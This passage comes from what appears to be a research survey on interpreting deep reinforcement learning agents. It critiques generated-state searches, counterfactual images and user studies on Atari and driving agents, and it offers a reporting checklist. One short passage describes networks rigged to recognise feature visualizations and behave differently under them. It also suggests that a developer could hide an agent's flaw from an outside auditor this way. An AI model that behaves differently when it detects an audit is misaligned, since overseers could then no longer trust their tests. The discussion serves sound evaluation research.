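| "Up" overtakes them in good time, but only with a diver aboard | It has learned when to surface, and something else causes the deaths |

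The same experiment could explain why low-oxygen screens turned up in searches for both high and low values. A submarine with little oxygen and an enemy in its sights may be about to score, while a submarine with no oxygen left is about to explode. The two results are consistent if the agent's Q-values hardly respond to oxygen until just before it runs out.

### Other reasons for not surfacing

The agent could show this pattern even if it recognizes the oxygen bar, because its discount factor of 0.95 gives it a short horizon and the main benefit of surfacing is the points it can score afterwards. If reaching the surface takes longer than that horizon, the threat of suffocation starts to lower the Q-values only when it is too late to escape. The agent would then rate out-of-oxygen screens poorly and still suffocate. The discount-factor experiment by Guo and colleagues fits this explanation,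 though it used a different training algorithm.

Too little training is another possibility. Rupprecht and colleagues trained their Atari agents for two million steps. François-Lavet and colleagues trained theirs for at least 20 million and still got very uneven results in Seaquest. When they raised the discount factor gradually during training, five runs that differed only in their random seed had best scores of 2,570, 2,575, 2,583, 11,030 and 11,717. The three low-scoring agents apparently got stuck with a mediocre strategy. A flaw in one trained agent may therefore be due to chance in that training run.

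The rollouts cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the agent would suffocate under any of them. A researcher could train agents with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99 for 2 million and 20 million steps, with five seeds per combination. If the agents at 0.99 surface and those at 0.95 do not, even after long training, the horizon is the likely cause. If agents at both factors surface after long training, the original agent was undertrained.

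The cause of death is also an imprecise measure. An agent that is very good at dodging enemies will die mostly of suffocation even if it surfaces fairly often, because little else kills it. Counting how often the agent heads for the surface when oxygen is low and it has a diver aboard would be more informative. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for recording behavior in detail. They trained agents to forage for food in a simulated world and found that agents with similar final scores could behave very differently. They froze the agents' weights, tested the agents in new arenas, and logged every action along with the state of the environment.

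### Driving: braking on an empty road

For the driving experiments, Rupprecht and colleagues built a 3D simulator and trained an agent with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm. The agent had to drive as fast as possible without swerving or hitting pedestrians who crossed the road. Its input was eight consecutive frames, each containing the distance to every visible surface, a grayscale picture, and a semantic segmentation, which labels each pixel as road, car, person and so on.

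The researchers searched for states that made the agent brake and published three random samples. Cars and people appeared prominently, as they should, but one image showed an empty road, and the researchers concluded that the agent brakes unnecessarily. They note that inappropriate braking is a well-known issue in automated driving, which makes the flaw plausible but is not evidence about this agent. They do not report a rollout to check whether the agent brakes on empty roads.

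One image out of three is very little evidence of how common the problem is. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of empty roads among such images runs from about 1% to 91%. The agent's input may also have contained an obstacle that the published image doesn't show. That image shows only the segmentation from the first of the eight frames, so a pedestrian could have appeared in a later frame, or the distance or grayscale channels could have contained an obstacle missing from the segmentation.

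As with any single-action search, it is also unclear whether the agent would have chosen to brake. A search that started from an empty road and hardly moved would produce an image exactly like this one.

This claim is easy to test in the simulator. A researcher can let the agent drive on roads with no cars or people and count how often it brakes. Some of that braking may be sensible, since the agent must also avoid swerving and may need to slow down for a bend. The test should therefore include straight roads, and the researcher should compare the braking rate there with the rate when a person is crossing.

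### Driving: pedestrians who don't look

For a planned check in the second driving experiment, Rupprecht and colleagues made two versions of the simulator. In the "reasonable pedestrians" version, people crossed the road only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. In the "distracted pedestrians" version, they crossed while looking at their phones and paid no attention to cars. The agent trained only with reasonable pedestrians. Its input was four segmentation frames of 128 by 128 pixels.

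The researchers then searched for states in which the agent expected a low future reward and examined 16 samples. The images contained other cars, traffic lights and intersections, but none showed the agent's car about to hit a person. They inferred that the agent had not learned how serious hitting a pedestrian is. When they put the agent in the version with distracted pedestrians, it ran people over.

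This rollout has a clear advantage over the one in Seaquest because it tests the agent in a situation that its training did not cover. With reasonable pedestrians, the agent might have driven for hours without hitting anyone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2025) uses altered versions of Atari games for the same purpose. One Pong agent had a perfect score in the normal game, and maps of what influenced it looked sensible, but it could no longer catch the ball after Delfosse and colleagues changed the opponent's behavior.

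The results of the driving rollout do not include how many people the agent hit or how often a careful driver would have hit them. If a pedestrian steps out one meter in front of a moving car, no agent can stop in time. A baseline could be an agent trained with distracted pedestrians or a simple program that brakes whenever a person is in the lane ahead.

### Why a missing image is weak evidence

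Unlike the other two findings, this one rests on something missing from the images, and the generator may be the reason it is missing. Rupprecht and colleagues train each generator on frames from the agent's own runs. If the frames for this one came from the version with reasonable pedestrians, they would have contained few or no people directly in front of a moving car. The decoder may then be unable to draw such a scene, or the search penalty may steer the search away from the rare latent vectors that produce it. The saliency weighting makes this worse, because a generator can leave out any object that has little effect on the agent's output.

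The absence of collisions from the generated images is evidence about the agent only if the generator can draw collisions. As an invented example, suppose it can, and that collisions appear in 25% of the low-value images for an agent that rates them as very bad, but in 1% for an agent that is indifferent to them. The probability of seeing no collision in 16 images is then $0.75^{16}$, or about 1%, for the first agent and $0.99^{16}$, or about 85%, for the second. If the generator cannot draw collisions, the probability is 100% for both.

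| Can the generator draw collisions? | No collision in 16 images, agent rates them as bad | No collision in 16 images, agent is indifferent | Strength of evidence for indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1% | 85% | 85 to 1 |
| No | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |
| 20% chance that it can | 80% | 97% | 1.2 to 1 |

If a researcher thinks there is only a 20% chance that the generator can draw a collision, the absence of collisions from its images provides almost no evidence about the agent. More images would not help much, because they would all come from the same generator.

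The rollout supports the practical conclusion that this agent is dangerous around careless pedestrians, but not the reasoning that led to it. Anyone who knew that the agent had trained only with careful pedestrians could have predicted the result without looking at the images. The rollout also doesn't show whether the agent was indifferent to the people in front of it or expected a bad outcome but had not learned to brake. The second possibility would be the same kind of flaw as registering low oxygen without surfacing.

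Two measurements would separate the agent's contribution from the generator's. The researcher saves moments just before a collision in the distracted version and renders each one with and without the pedestrian. Giving the agent both renderings shows whether it expects less reward when the pedestrian is there. Passing the rendering with the pedestrian through the generator's encoder and decoder shows whether the pedestrian still appears in the output.

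| Does the pedestrian survive reconstruction? | Does the expected reward fall? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The agent is indifferent, and the missing images may have reflected this |
| No | No | The agent is indifferent, but the images could not have shown it |
| Yes | Yes | The agent registers the danger, and the search failed to find it |
| No | Yes | The agent registers the danger, and the generator probably hid it |

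In the first case, the search penalty could still have kept collisions out of the results. To check, the researcher can train a new generator on frames from both versions of the simulator, leave the agent unchanged, and repeat the search. The training should not weight errors by the agent's saliency alone, or the new generator may also leave out the pedestrians.

Generating images for a second agent gives a further check on claims about the first. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) does this with counterfactual images, which are real frames altered so that the agent chooses a different action. It includes examples for two Space Invaders agents, one of which could not see the laser cannon that the player controls. For this flawed agent, two different generators left the cannon in place in the published examples, even when the new action was the opposite of the old one. For the normal agent, both generators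 sometimes changed the cannon. Since the generators were able to change it, the fact that they left it in place for the flawed agent is some evidence about that agent. The equivalent comparison in the driving experiment would use low-value images from an agent that had trained with distracted pedestrians.

### Who finds the flaw, and how quickly

Rupprecht and colleagues acknowledge that they could have found the Seaquest flaw by going through the 10,000 frames they had recorded to train the generator. They say that reviewing a handful of generated samples is significantly easier. This is plausible, but they did not time either method. A fair comparison would include the four hours of generator training and the time spent choosing targets and settings, although a researcher examining one agent in many ways needs to train the generator only once.

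The people who interpreted the images also knew a lot about the agents. In the second driving experiment, they had designed the training environment and knew that no pedestrian in it behaved carelessly. They may have noticed the missing collisions because they were looking for them.

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* uses a better design. The participants, who were not machine learning experts, had to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. They all saw both agents with and without explanations. For one group, the explanations were images from the generator, and for the other, they came from a simpler nearest-neighbor baseline.

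The same design would work for latent searches. Each participant would see unlabeled sets of images from a flawed and a normal agent, in random order, then choose the flawed agent and describe its flaw. About half would choose correctly by guessing. Fifteen correct choices out of 20 would be unlikely by chance, since guessing would produce at least that many only about 2% of the time. Comparing these participants with a second group that watched recorded play for the same length of time would show whether the generated images had any advantage.

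### Whether the network processes these images normally

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) argue more generally, in *Don't trust your eyes*, that optimized images can be a poor guide to how a network processes ordinary input. They studied image classifiers and feature visualizations, the images that activation maximization produces for a chosen unit.

The researchers first built networks with misleading feature visualizations. In one network, they added a small circuit that detects whether the input is a natural photograph or a feature visualization. A unit that responds to feathers in photographs still does so, but when the input is a visualization, the circuit switches the unit to a different signal, so searching for an image that activates it produces a donut. The researchers applied this to the whole last layer and could make the visualizations show anything they chose, while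 the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second technique, they made all 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly the same image, with no loss of accuracy.

Few people would rig their own Atari agent to mislead a test that uses generated states, but a developer who wanted to hide a flaw from an outside auditor might. The developer could add a detector that recognizes generated states and changes how the agent responds to them. A learned generator makes this deception harder because its states look more like real input, but a detector might still recognize them by their blur.

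Geirhos and colleagues then tested an ordinary, unmanipulated classifier. If a visualization of "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. They measured how similar the two sets of activations were in each layer, on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The similarity was near 0 for about the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

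This result does not transfer directly to latent searches, because the visualizations came from a search that used no generator trained on real images. But it also shows a gap in the method. The generator's loss compares only the agent's final outputs, so nothing ensures that the agent's intermediate layers respond to a reconstruction as they do to the real frame.

The test is easy to adapt. In Seaquest, a researcher can compare the agent's activations on three pairs of images: two real low-oxygen frames, a real low-oxygen frame and a real full-oxygen frame, and a real and a generated low-oxygen frame. If $c_{\text{same}}$, $c_{\text{diff}}$ and $c_{\text{gen}}$ are the average similarities for these pairs, the score for a layer is

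$$\frac{c_{\text{gen}} - c_{\text{diff}}}{c_{\text{same}} - c_{\text{diff}}}.$$

With similarities of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.62, the score is 0.73, so the agent processes the generated frames largely like real ones. A score near 0 would mean that the generated oxygen bar looks right to a person but affects the agent differently. The frames should otherwise be as alike as possible, because other differences, such as the number of enemies, could dominate the score. A high score is necessary but not sufficient for trusting an image.

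The third argument from Geirhos and colleagues is mathematical. A search for extreme activations finds, at best, the inputs where a function is highest and lowest. They prove that if nothing else is known about a neural network, these two points are not enough to guarantee a correct prediction of the function's value at any other input, or even of whether that value is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Two Seaquest agents could therefore have the same highest-rated and lowest-rated screens but rate all the other screens differently.

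The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed in the worst case, and a trained agent may be much more regular than that. Searching from many starting points and with several targets also provides more information than a single maximum and minimum. But the agent still has to be tested on ordinary states, however many extreme images the search produces.

Some later work tries to make visualizations more faithful by addressing the gap between optimized and real inputs. *VITAL* (2025) aims to align the distribution of visualizations with that of real images, and *Feature Accentuation* (2024) examines what features respond to in natural images. The mathematical limit still applies to any method that only searches for the strongest response.

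Geirhos and colleagues recommend the technique for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim, and they advise combining it with real samples. The Seaquest rollouts and the test with distracted pedestrians follow this advice. When the submarine runs out of oxygen in the real game, that result does not depend on how the agent processed the generated image. The objection does apply to the claim about braking on empty roads, which only an image supports.

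### A checklist for reporting a finding

1. Write down the claim before running the agent, including the behavior that would refute it.
2. Report the target function, the search settings, the number of images and how many of them show the feature.
3. Give the same count for random draws from the generator and for recorded frames.
4. List the agent's full output for each image and the action it would choose.
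5. If the claim depends on something missing from the images, show that the generator can draw it.
6. Run the agent in real states where the claim applies. Report how often the predicted behavior occurs and over how many runs.
7. Change one element of the game at a time to find out what causes the behavior.
8. Repeat the search and the rollouts with other training seeds and with a comparison agent that lacks the flaw.
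9. Name the explanations that the tests have not ruled out.

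## Testing whether the generated states are realistic and new

A generated frame can be realistic in one sense and not in another. A Seaquest screen with two player submarines may have sharp outlines and the right colors, although the game only ever shows one. Four questions need separate tests:

| Question | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the frame look like the game? | People rate real and generated frames in random order | Broken rules that only an experienced player would notice |
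| Does the agent respond to it as to a real frame? | Compare the agent's output with its output for a real frame of the same situation | Visible errors that the agent ignores |
| Could the game ever reach it? | Find the situation in real play | Reachable situations that no run happened to produce |
| Does it differ from the training frames? | Compare it with the nearest training frame | Blur and impossible objects, which also count as differences |

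The same frame can pass some of these tests and fail others. An exact copy of a training frame looks right, the agent responds to it normally, and it is certainly reachable, but it isn't new. A fooling example is new but looks nothing like the game.

### How far the frames are from the training data

Rupprecht and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method can produce states missing from the recorded frames, since a researcher could then examine situations that nobody had thought to include in the simulator. To test whether the generated states were new, they sampled from their driving-simulator generator and found the training frame closest to each sample by mean squared difference. They counted a pixel as different if a color channel differed by 25% or more.

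| Share of pixels that differ from the nearest training frame | Share of samples |
|---|---|
| Over 10% | 99% |
| Over 20% | 73% |
| Over 30% | 16% |
| Over 40% | 4% |
| Over 50% | 1% |
| Over 60% | 1% |
| Over 70% | 0% |

The average sample differed in about 25% of its pixels. The researchers consider this high, because the road, buildings and sky have much the same layout in every frame.

These figures make it unlikely that the generator returns its training frames unchanged. They are weaker evidence that the scenes are new, because blur also changes pixels. Suppose a car with a brightness of 0.3 stands in front of a wall with a brightness of 0.9, and the decoder blurs the edge between them to 0.6. The blurred pixels become 100% brighter on the car's side and 33% darker on the wall's side, so they all count as different. If the outlines in a frame of 128 by 128 pixels total 800 pixels in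 length, a blur two pixels wide on each side changes 3,200 pixels, or about 20% of the frame. A blurred copy of a training frame would then pass as new at the 10% threshold.

An impossible scene would also pass the novelty test. A large bus floating in the sky is far from every training frame because the simulator never produces one. A generator that makes worse mistakes can therefore get a better novelty score.

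Rupprecht and colleagues omit two comparisons that would make the figures easier to interpret. The first is between each training frame and its own reconstruction, which would show how much of the difference comes from blur. If reconstructions already differ from their originals in 20% of pixels, a sample that differs in 25% may contain little that is new. The second is between real frames from a fresh run and their nearest training frames. If these also differ in about 25% of pixels, the generated frames are about as new as frames from ordinary driving.

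Counting changed pixels can also miss real differences between Atari screens. An object of 60 pixels that moves changes at most 120 of the 7,056 pixels in an 84-by-84 frame. Moving five such objects changes at most 8.5% of the frame, so a different arrangement of enemies could fall below the 10% threshold.

For Seaquest, the researchers compared one frame generated in a search for decisive states with two training frames. The first was the closest in pixel distance, a measure they consider not very meaningful because the background dominates it. The second had the closest score on the target function and showed the submarine in a similar situation, but with the enemies in different places. They conclude from this example and the driving results that the generator can produce unseen states and does not overfit to its training set.

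The Seaquest example is only weak evidence for this, because it is a single frame and matching by score compares just one number. If the scores of 10,000 training frames were spread evenly between 0 and 2, about 50 frames would lie within 0.005 of any given score, and they could show very different situations. Comparing the positions of objects would be a better test, since a new arrangement of enemies is the kind of novelty that matters here.

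A generated state can easily pass the test of being absent from the training frames. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* searched 25 million recorded Space Invaders frames for ones that closely matched particular screens but on which the agent would choose a different action, and did not always find one. The generator here has only 10,000 training frames, so many real frames from a fresh run are probably absent from its training set too.

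A frame can also be missing from the generator's data without being new to the agent. The Atari agents in the main study trained for two million steps, so they saw far more of the game than the generator did. An agent that makes a bad decision on such a frame may have met the same situation many times in training.

### Why play cannot continue from a generated frame

An emulator computes each new screen from the game's memory, which holds positions, directions, timers and counters. The decoder produces only colors, so the emulator can't continue the game from a generated screen. The memory generally can't be recovered from the screen either, because some generated screens match no memory state and others can match several. For example, two memory states can produce the same screen even though an enemy is about to turn left in one and right in the other.

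It is hard to judge by eye whether a screen is possible. In some games, the Atari 2600 cannot draw every moving object in every frame, so objects flicker. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) shows a real screenshot of the maze game Amidar in which an enemy appears to be missing for this reason. A missing enemy therefore does not prove that a generated frame is impossible.

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) classifies states by how an agent could get into them. On-policy states are those the agent reaches by following its own policy. Off-policy states can be reached only by following a different policy. Unreachable states cannot arise from the normal start under any policy, although the game's rules still define what would happen next. Strictly, a state counts as reachable if its probability exceeds a small threshold.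 An arbitrary arrangement of pixels belongs to none of these groups, because the rules do not apply to it.

A generated frame could show any of them, and a bad decision by the agent means something different in each case:

| What the frame shows | Example | Meaning of a bad decision |
|---|---|---|
| An on-policy state | A submarine low on oxygen, for an agent that rarely surfaces | The agent loses points in ordinary play |
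| An off-policy state | The same agent's submarine back at the surface with several divers aboard | The agent would play badly if something put it there |
| An unreachable state | An Amidar level that begins with a distant piece of track already filled in | The agent has not learned a general rule, but this costs it nothing in the normal game |
| No state of the game | Two player submarines in Seaquest | None for actual play |

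Running the game can show that a situation is reachable, but it can hardly prove that one is unreachable. Witty and colleagues describe three ways of getting an agent into off-policy states. The researcher can let the agent play and then force random actions, start it from a position that a human player reached, or have it take over partway through another agent's game. These methods also help the researcher look for a real match for a generated frame. If an agent never surfaces, having it take over from one that does would provide situations missing from its own recordings. After finding a match, the researcher can save the emulator's memory and continue playing from there.

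### Rebuilding a situation in an editable game

If no recorded state matches a generated one, a researcher can build the situation in a game that allows editing. Toybox reimplements the Atari games Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders, and lets a researcher pause at any point, export the game's state, change it and resume. Tosch and colleagues needed fewer than 200 lines of code for each of their experiments, not counting the code that loads the agents.

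Witty and colleagues tested such an edit in Amidar, a game where the player moves along a grid of tracks, earns a reward the first time it crosses each line segment, and must avoid five enemies. They wrote their own editable version of the game, Intervenidar, and trained a DQN on it. They filled in a single segment at the start of the game and changed nothing else. The agent could never have seen this state in training. The level should have been slightly easier, since there was less left to fill, but the agent earned about a tenth as much reward as it did without the edit.

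They measured two quantities in states like this one. One is the total reward that the agent collects from there. A low total can mean that the agent plays badly or that the state is difficult for anyone, so they also trained benchmark agents under the altered conditions. The other is the value estimate error,

$$\hat{v}(s) - v_\pi(s),$$

which is the agent's estimate of its future reward minus the discounted reward that it earns on average when it plays on from the state. A large positive error means that the agent overrates its position.

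The same comparison can separate an agent's errors from a generator's. A researcher rebuilds the generated situation, records the agent's value for the generated frame and for the rebuilt one, and then lets the agent play on. With invented numbers:

| Value for the generated frame | Value for the rebuilt frame | Average discounted reward from play | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 | The agent judges the situation correctly |
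| 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.5 | The agent overrates the situation |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | The agent judges the real situation correctly, and the generated frame misled it |

The rebuilt frame provides a comparison that the reconstruction test cannot. The researcher must also rebuild the older frames in the agent's input, or the agent may respond to a difference in movement. The rebuilt frames must include every detail the agent might be using, and a person can easily miss one. If the two values disagree, the researcher should check the two pictures for differences before attributing the disagreement to the generator.

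Editing one value does not always have a lasting effect. In Amidar, the enemies appear to follow fixed loops, probably from a table that gives their position at each moment. If a researcher moves an enemy next to the player, the enemy jumps to the next position in its table. Tosch and colleagues therefore replaced the table with other rules of movement, including enemies that chase the player on sight.

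The researchers then started all the enemies close to the player to see whether an agent had learned to avoid them. It did surprisingly well, but only because it used the jump button at the start of the game to get past them. When the researchers disabled jumping, the agent died quickly under every rule for enemy movement except the table it had trained with. It had apparently largely memorized the enemies' paths instead of learning to keep away from them.

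In a Breakout experiment, the ball started at 72 different angles. The agent handled most of them, including some it may never have seen in training. But when the ball moved vertically, the agent sometimes kept hitting it with the exact center of the paddle, so the ball went up and down the same line and the score stopped rising. A search for low-value states might find a frame with the ball directly above the paddle, but a still image could not show that the agent gets stuck in a loop.

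The reimplementations are not exact copies. *ToyBox* (2018), an earlier paper on the project, describes the graphics as nearly indistinguishable from the original, but an exact match of the physics, including its bugs, as nearly impossible. Tosch and colleagues compared the two versions using three training algorithms with ten random seeds each and found similar performance in Breakout and Amidar. Scores in Space Invaders were not comparable because Toybox has only the first level.

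Similar scores after training do not guarantee that an agent trained on the original game will play equally well in the copy. The researcher should first run the agent in the unedited copy. If its score drops there, a drop after an edit is hard to interpret.

Toybox also has no Seaquest, so researchers cannot use it to test the low-oxygen finding. They have to edit the original game's memory instead, which requires knowing which of its 128 bytes hold the oxygen level, the number of divers and the positions of the objects.

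### Whether people can tell generated frames from real ones

The closest evidence from people is about counterfactual states (also called counterfactual images), which a generator creates by making the smallest change to a real frame that leads the agent to choose a different action. These results may not apply to a latent search for extreme values, because it has no original frame to stay close to.

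In *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019) asked 30 people who were not machine learning experts to rate Space Invaders images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). The participants first played the game for five minutes. They then saw 30 images in random order: ten from the game, ten from the full method and ten from a simplified generator.

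| Source of the images | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Simplified generator | 1.93 |
| Full method | 4.00 |
| Actual game | 4.97 |

Frames generated by the full method scored almost a point lower for realism than frames from the actual game. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.458), but this does not show that the two are equally realistic. Participants were also unsure about the real frames, which they rated on average as real in most parts. They had played the game for only five minutes, so they may have missed generated frames that look good but break its rules.

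One generated Seaquest frame contained two player submarines, although no training frame did. The generator had apparently combined two possible positions for the submarine. Small objects, including shots in Space Invaders, also sometimes disappeared.

The same 30 people rated their own understanding of the agent before and after seeing ten counterfactual states. Ratings rose for 15 people, fell for eight and stayed the same for seven, a change that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.098). Self-ratings are also a poor measure of actual understanding, and the researchers acknowledged that an objective measure would be better.

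### Whether the frames help people find a flaw

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, the 2021 continuation of this work, used the objective task of telling a flawed Space Invaders agent from a normal one. The two scored almost the same, but the flawed agent could not see the player's own ship. The researchers had tried other kinds of blindness, but these were too easy to notice or did not produce a usable flawed agent. For example, an agent that could see only half the screen played only in that half.

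Sixty people watched a video of each agent and tried to say which one was flawed and what it could not see. They then studied 20 explanations, ten for each agent, and answered again. Each explanation showed a real frame, a second frame and a picture highlighting the differences. For half of the participants, the second frame was an altered one from the generator, while for the other half it was the nearest real frame in the recording of 25 million on which the agent took a different action.

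| | Generated frames | Nearest real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the flawed agent after the videos | 57% | 63% |
| Chose the flawed agent after the explanations | 90% | 47% |
| Also named the flaw after the videos | 0% | 0% |
| Also named the flaw after the explanations | 60% | 17% |

The decline from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant, but the real frames clearly did not help much. About 12.5% of people would pick the right agent and name its flaw by guessing, close to the 17% who did so with real frames. Practice also can't be the main reason the first group improved, because the second group had the same amount of it.

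The real frames were often very different from the frame they were meant to explain. Some showed extra aliens or a game that had just restarted. For the agent that could not see its own ship, some showed the ship in a different position. The ship never moved in the generated frames, so people could notice that it had no influence on the agent. In this task, staying close to the original frame was more useful than perfect realism.

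The comparison was not completely even. The researchers used different rules to choose the new action in the two groups, and they say they did this to give each method its best images. They also adjusted a generator setting for the flawed agent to make the changes more visible.

In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), Huber and colleagues tested whether generated frames really change the agent's action. They compared the earlier method with their own, which treats each action as a visual style and trains a network to convert frames from one style to another. They fed each generated frame back to the agent and counted how often it took the intended action:

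| Agent | Earlier method | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, default rewards | 28% | 59% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded only for eating power pills | 20% | 49% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for surviving ghosts | 20% | 46% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% |
| Space Invaders, cannot see its ship | 17% | 53% |

The last two rows cover the same pair of agents as the 2021 study. In that study, 90% of participants found the flawed agent using the earlier method, but in this test more than 80% of that method's frames did not have the intended effect. People can therefore reach the right conclusion from images that misrepresent what would change the agent's decision. Huber and colleagues suggest that the method works for finding the flawed agent because it leaves irrelevant objects unchanged.

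The percentages depend partly on how the researchers built the agent's input. They copied each generated frame four times, so the input showed no motion.

Even a high percentage would not show that the frames look real. *Counterfactual State Explanations* rejects the probability of the intended action as a measure of quality because an obviously fake image, or a change too small for a person to see, can also produce a high probability.

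Some frames from the earlier method were clearly unusable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reproduces one that is supposed to show when a Pac-Man agent would move left, but Ms. Pac-Man, the character the agent controls, is missing from it. In the corresponding frame from GANterfactual-RL, she is partly visible on the left side of the maze. The frame without her does not help explain the decision, even if the agent did choose "left" when given that frame.

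Huber and colleagues also ran a user study with the three Pac-Man agents. Participants saw five typical situations for each agent and had to choose the objects that mattered most to its strategy. They could score one point per agent.

| Explanations | Participants analyzed | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Real frames only | 30 | 0.80 |
| Real frames with the earlier method's edits | 28 | 1.18 |
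| Real frames with GANterfactual-RL's edits | 23 | 1.65 |

GANterfactual-RL did significantly better than real frames alone (p = 0.001) and than the earlier method (p = 0.038). However, the researchers recruited 30 people for each group but excluded seven from the GANterfactual-RL group. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the generated frames, which could not apply to the group that saw only real frames. The exclusions may have removed more inattentive people from the groups with generated frames and so exaggerated the benefit.

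The better understanding did not help participants in a second task, which was to choose which of two agents would score more points or survive longer. It also did not make them more satisfied with the explanations. People who saw the earlier method's frames were less satisfied than those who saw only real frames, and some participants in both groups that saw generated frames complained about visual errors.

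A free search for extreme values is likely to produce more such errors than these small edits, because it can move much farther from any real frame. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that gaps in the latent space can lead to unrealistic images even for counterfactual states.

Rupprecht and colleagues did not ask people to rate their frames. A rating study could mix real frames, reconstructions, random draws from the generator and search results. If people rate reconstructions well but not random draws, the latent space has gaps. If the random draws look real but the search results do not, the penalty in the search is probably too weak.

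## When recorded frames are the better choice

A researcher can also find extreme states without a generator by running the agent on every recorded frame, sorting the frames by the target function, and looking at the top of the list. In Seaquest, for example, the researcher could sort the generator's 10,000 training frames by the Q-value of "down" and count how many of the first 20 show a low oxygen bar.

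Rupprecht and colleagues considered a few generated samples easier to review than all 10,000 recorded frames, but they did not try sorting the recorded frames by score. Reviewing the top 20 would take no longer than reviewing 20 generated frames. Sorting would probably have worked fairly well, since the recorded frame closest in score to a generated Seaquest frame showed a similar situation.

A recorded frame also comes with the rest of the recording, so the researcher can see which action the agent took, watch the next few seconds, and add up the rewards that followed. If the agent gave "down" a high value when its oxygen bar was almost empty, the researcher can check whether it then suffocated.

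### Sorting frames and showing them to people

The top 20 frames may all come from the same moment of play. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm (Amir and Amir, 2018) addresses this problem. *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes how it works. While the agent plays, the program keeps a fixed number of states with the largest spread in Q-values, along with their neighboring frames, so that the viewer sees a short clip of each. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one in the collection, rather than the one with the smallest spread, and keeps whichever of the two has the larger spread. A state with a smaller spread can therefore stay if it shows something different. Either version would work with another target function in place of the spread.

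Clips chosen this way can help people judge an agent. According to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), study participants watched highlights from three Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training. They judged the agents' relative skill correctly, and did better than with other kinds of summary.

Huang and colleagues set a harder task, using two policies with similar overall results. Both steered a car past slower traffic on a simulated highway. On average, the policy trained for 10,000 iterations crashed once every 700 time steps, and the one trained for 3,000 crashed once every 640. The less trained policy failed in a few simple situations that the other could handle.

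The researchers recorded 10,000 time steps of each policy and kept the 10% in which the best action's value was furthest above the average action's. They grouped these states into ten clusters by the activity of the network's last hidden layer and showed the most critical state from each cluster. Sixty people took part, in three groups. One group saw these critical states, another saw a one-minute recording of each policy, and the third saw random states. All then rated how likely they would be to take control from each policy in various traffic situations.

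Only the group that had seen critical states was significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy (p = 0.001). Its trust ratings also favored the better policy, but not significantly. In the critical traffic situations, this group was less inclined than the other two to take control from either policy. Showing people a selection of decisive moments can therefore raise their trust in a weak agent as well as in a good one.

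In an earlier study by the same researchers, 72 people viewed hand-picked Pong states. Participants trusted the agent much less after seeing it make a wrong move, but leaving an important state out of the set did not lower their trust ratings. People may therefore overlook a flaw that shows up only as a missing image, whether the images are recorded or generated.

### Real and synthetic examples in a controlled test

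The closest controlled comparison of real and synthetic examples used an image classifier. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that strongly activated one feature of the network, then asked them which of two new photographs would also activate it.

| Reference images | Correct answers | Correct answers with a single reference image |
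|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82% | 65% |
| Real photographs | 92% | 73% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the synthetic images helped, but the photographs helped more. People were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts in neural networks did no better than other participants.

The result applies only partly to game frames. The synthetic images came from a search without a learned generator, and a generator trained on game frames should produce more readable ones. The test images were also photographs, which may have given reference photographs an advantage. However, a researcher studying a game-playing agent shares these participants' goal of predicting how a network will respond to real input.

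### Looking for surprises

Sorting by value finds only extreme values, and an agent can misjudge a state without giving it one. The CoinRun researchers therefore looked for moments when events did not match the agent's estimate. The simplest measure of this is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $V$ is the agent's value for a state. It compares the value at one moment with the reward and the value one step later. The researchers used a weighted sum of these differences over the following steps and picked out unusually high and low results.

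This led them to two errors in the agent's value, which in CoinRun is roughly its estimated chance of reaching the coin. One was the jump from 95% to 98% when the agent mistook a piece of background for a coin. In the other, the value fell from 94% to 85% for a single step when the network mistook the agent's own gray-blue figure, crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but the misread figure had the larger effect.

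If the value returned to 94% after the second error, $\delta$ was about −0.09 when the value fell and +0.09 when it rose again. Two large surprises in a row with opposite signs suggest a misreading, although a real danger that passes quickly could produce the same pattern.

A list of the highest and lowest values would probably have missed both errors. An estimate of 98% is ordinary for an agent that completes about 99.5% of its levels, and 85% is unlikely to be the lowest value in a long recording. A latent search for extreme values would have the same difficulty. A latent search over single frames also cannot look for surprise, because a generated frame has no next frame.

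Recordings can also explain failures that develop over several steps. In one case, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. The agent had no memory, so it drifted too far to the right, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it. No single frame from this sequence would show what went wrong.

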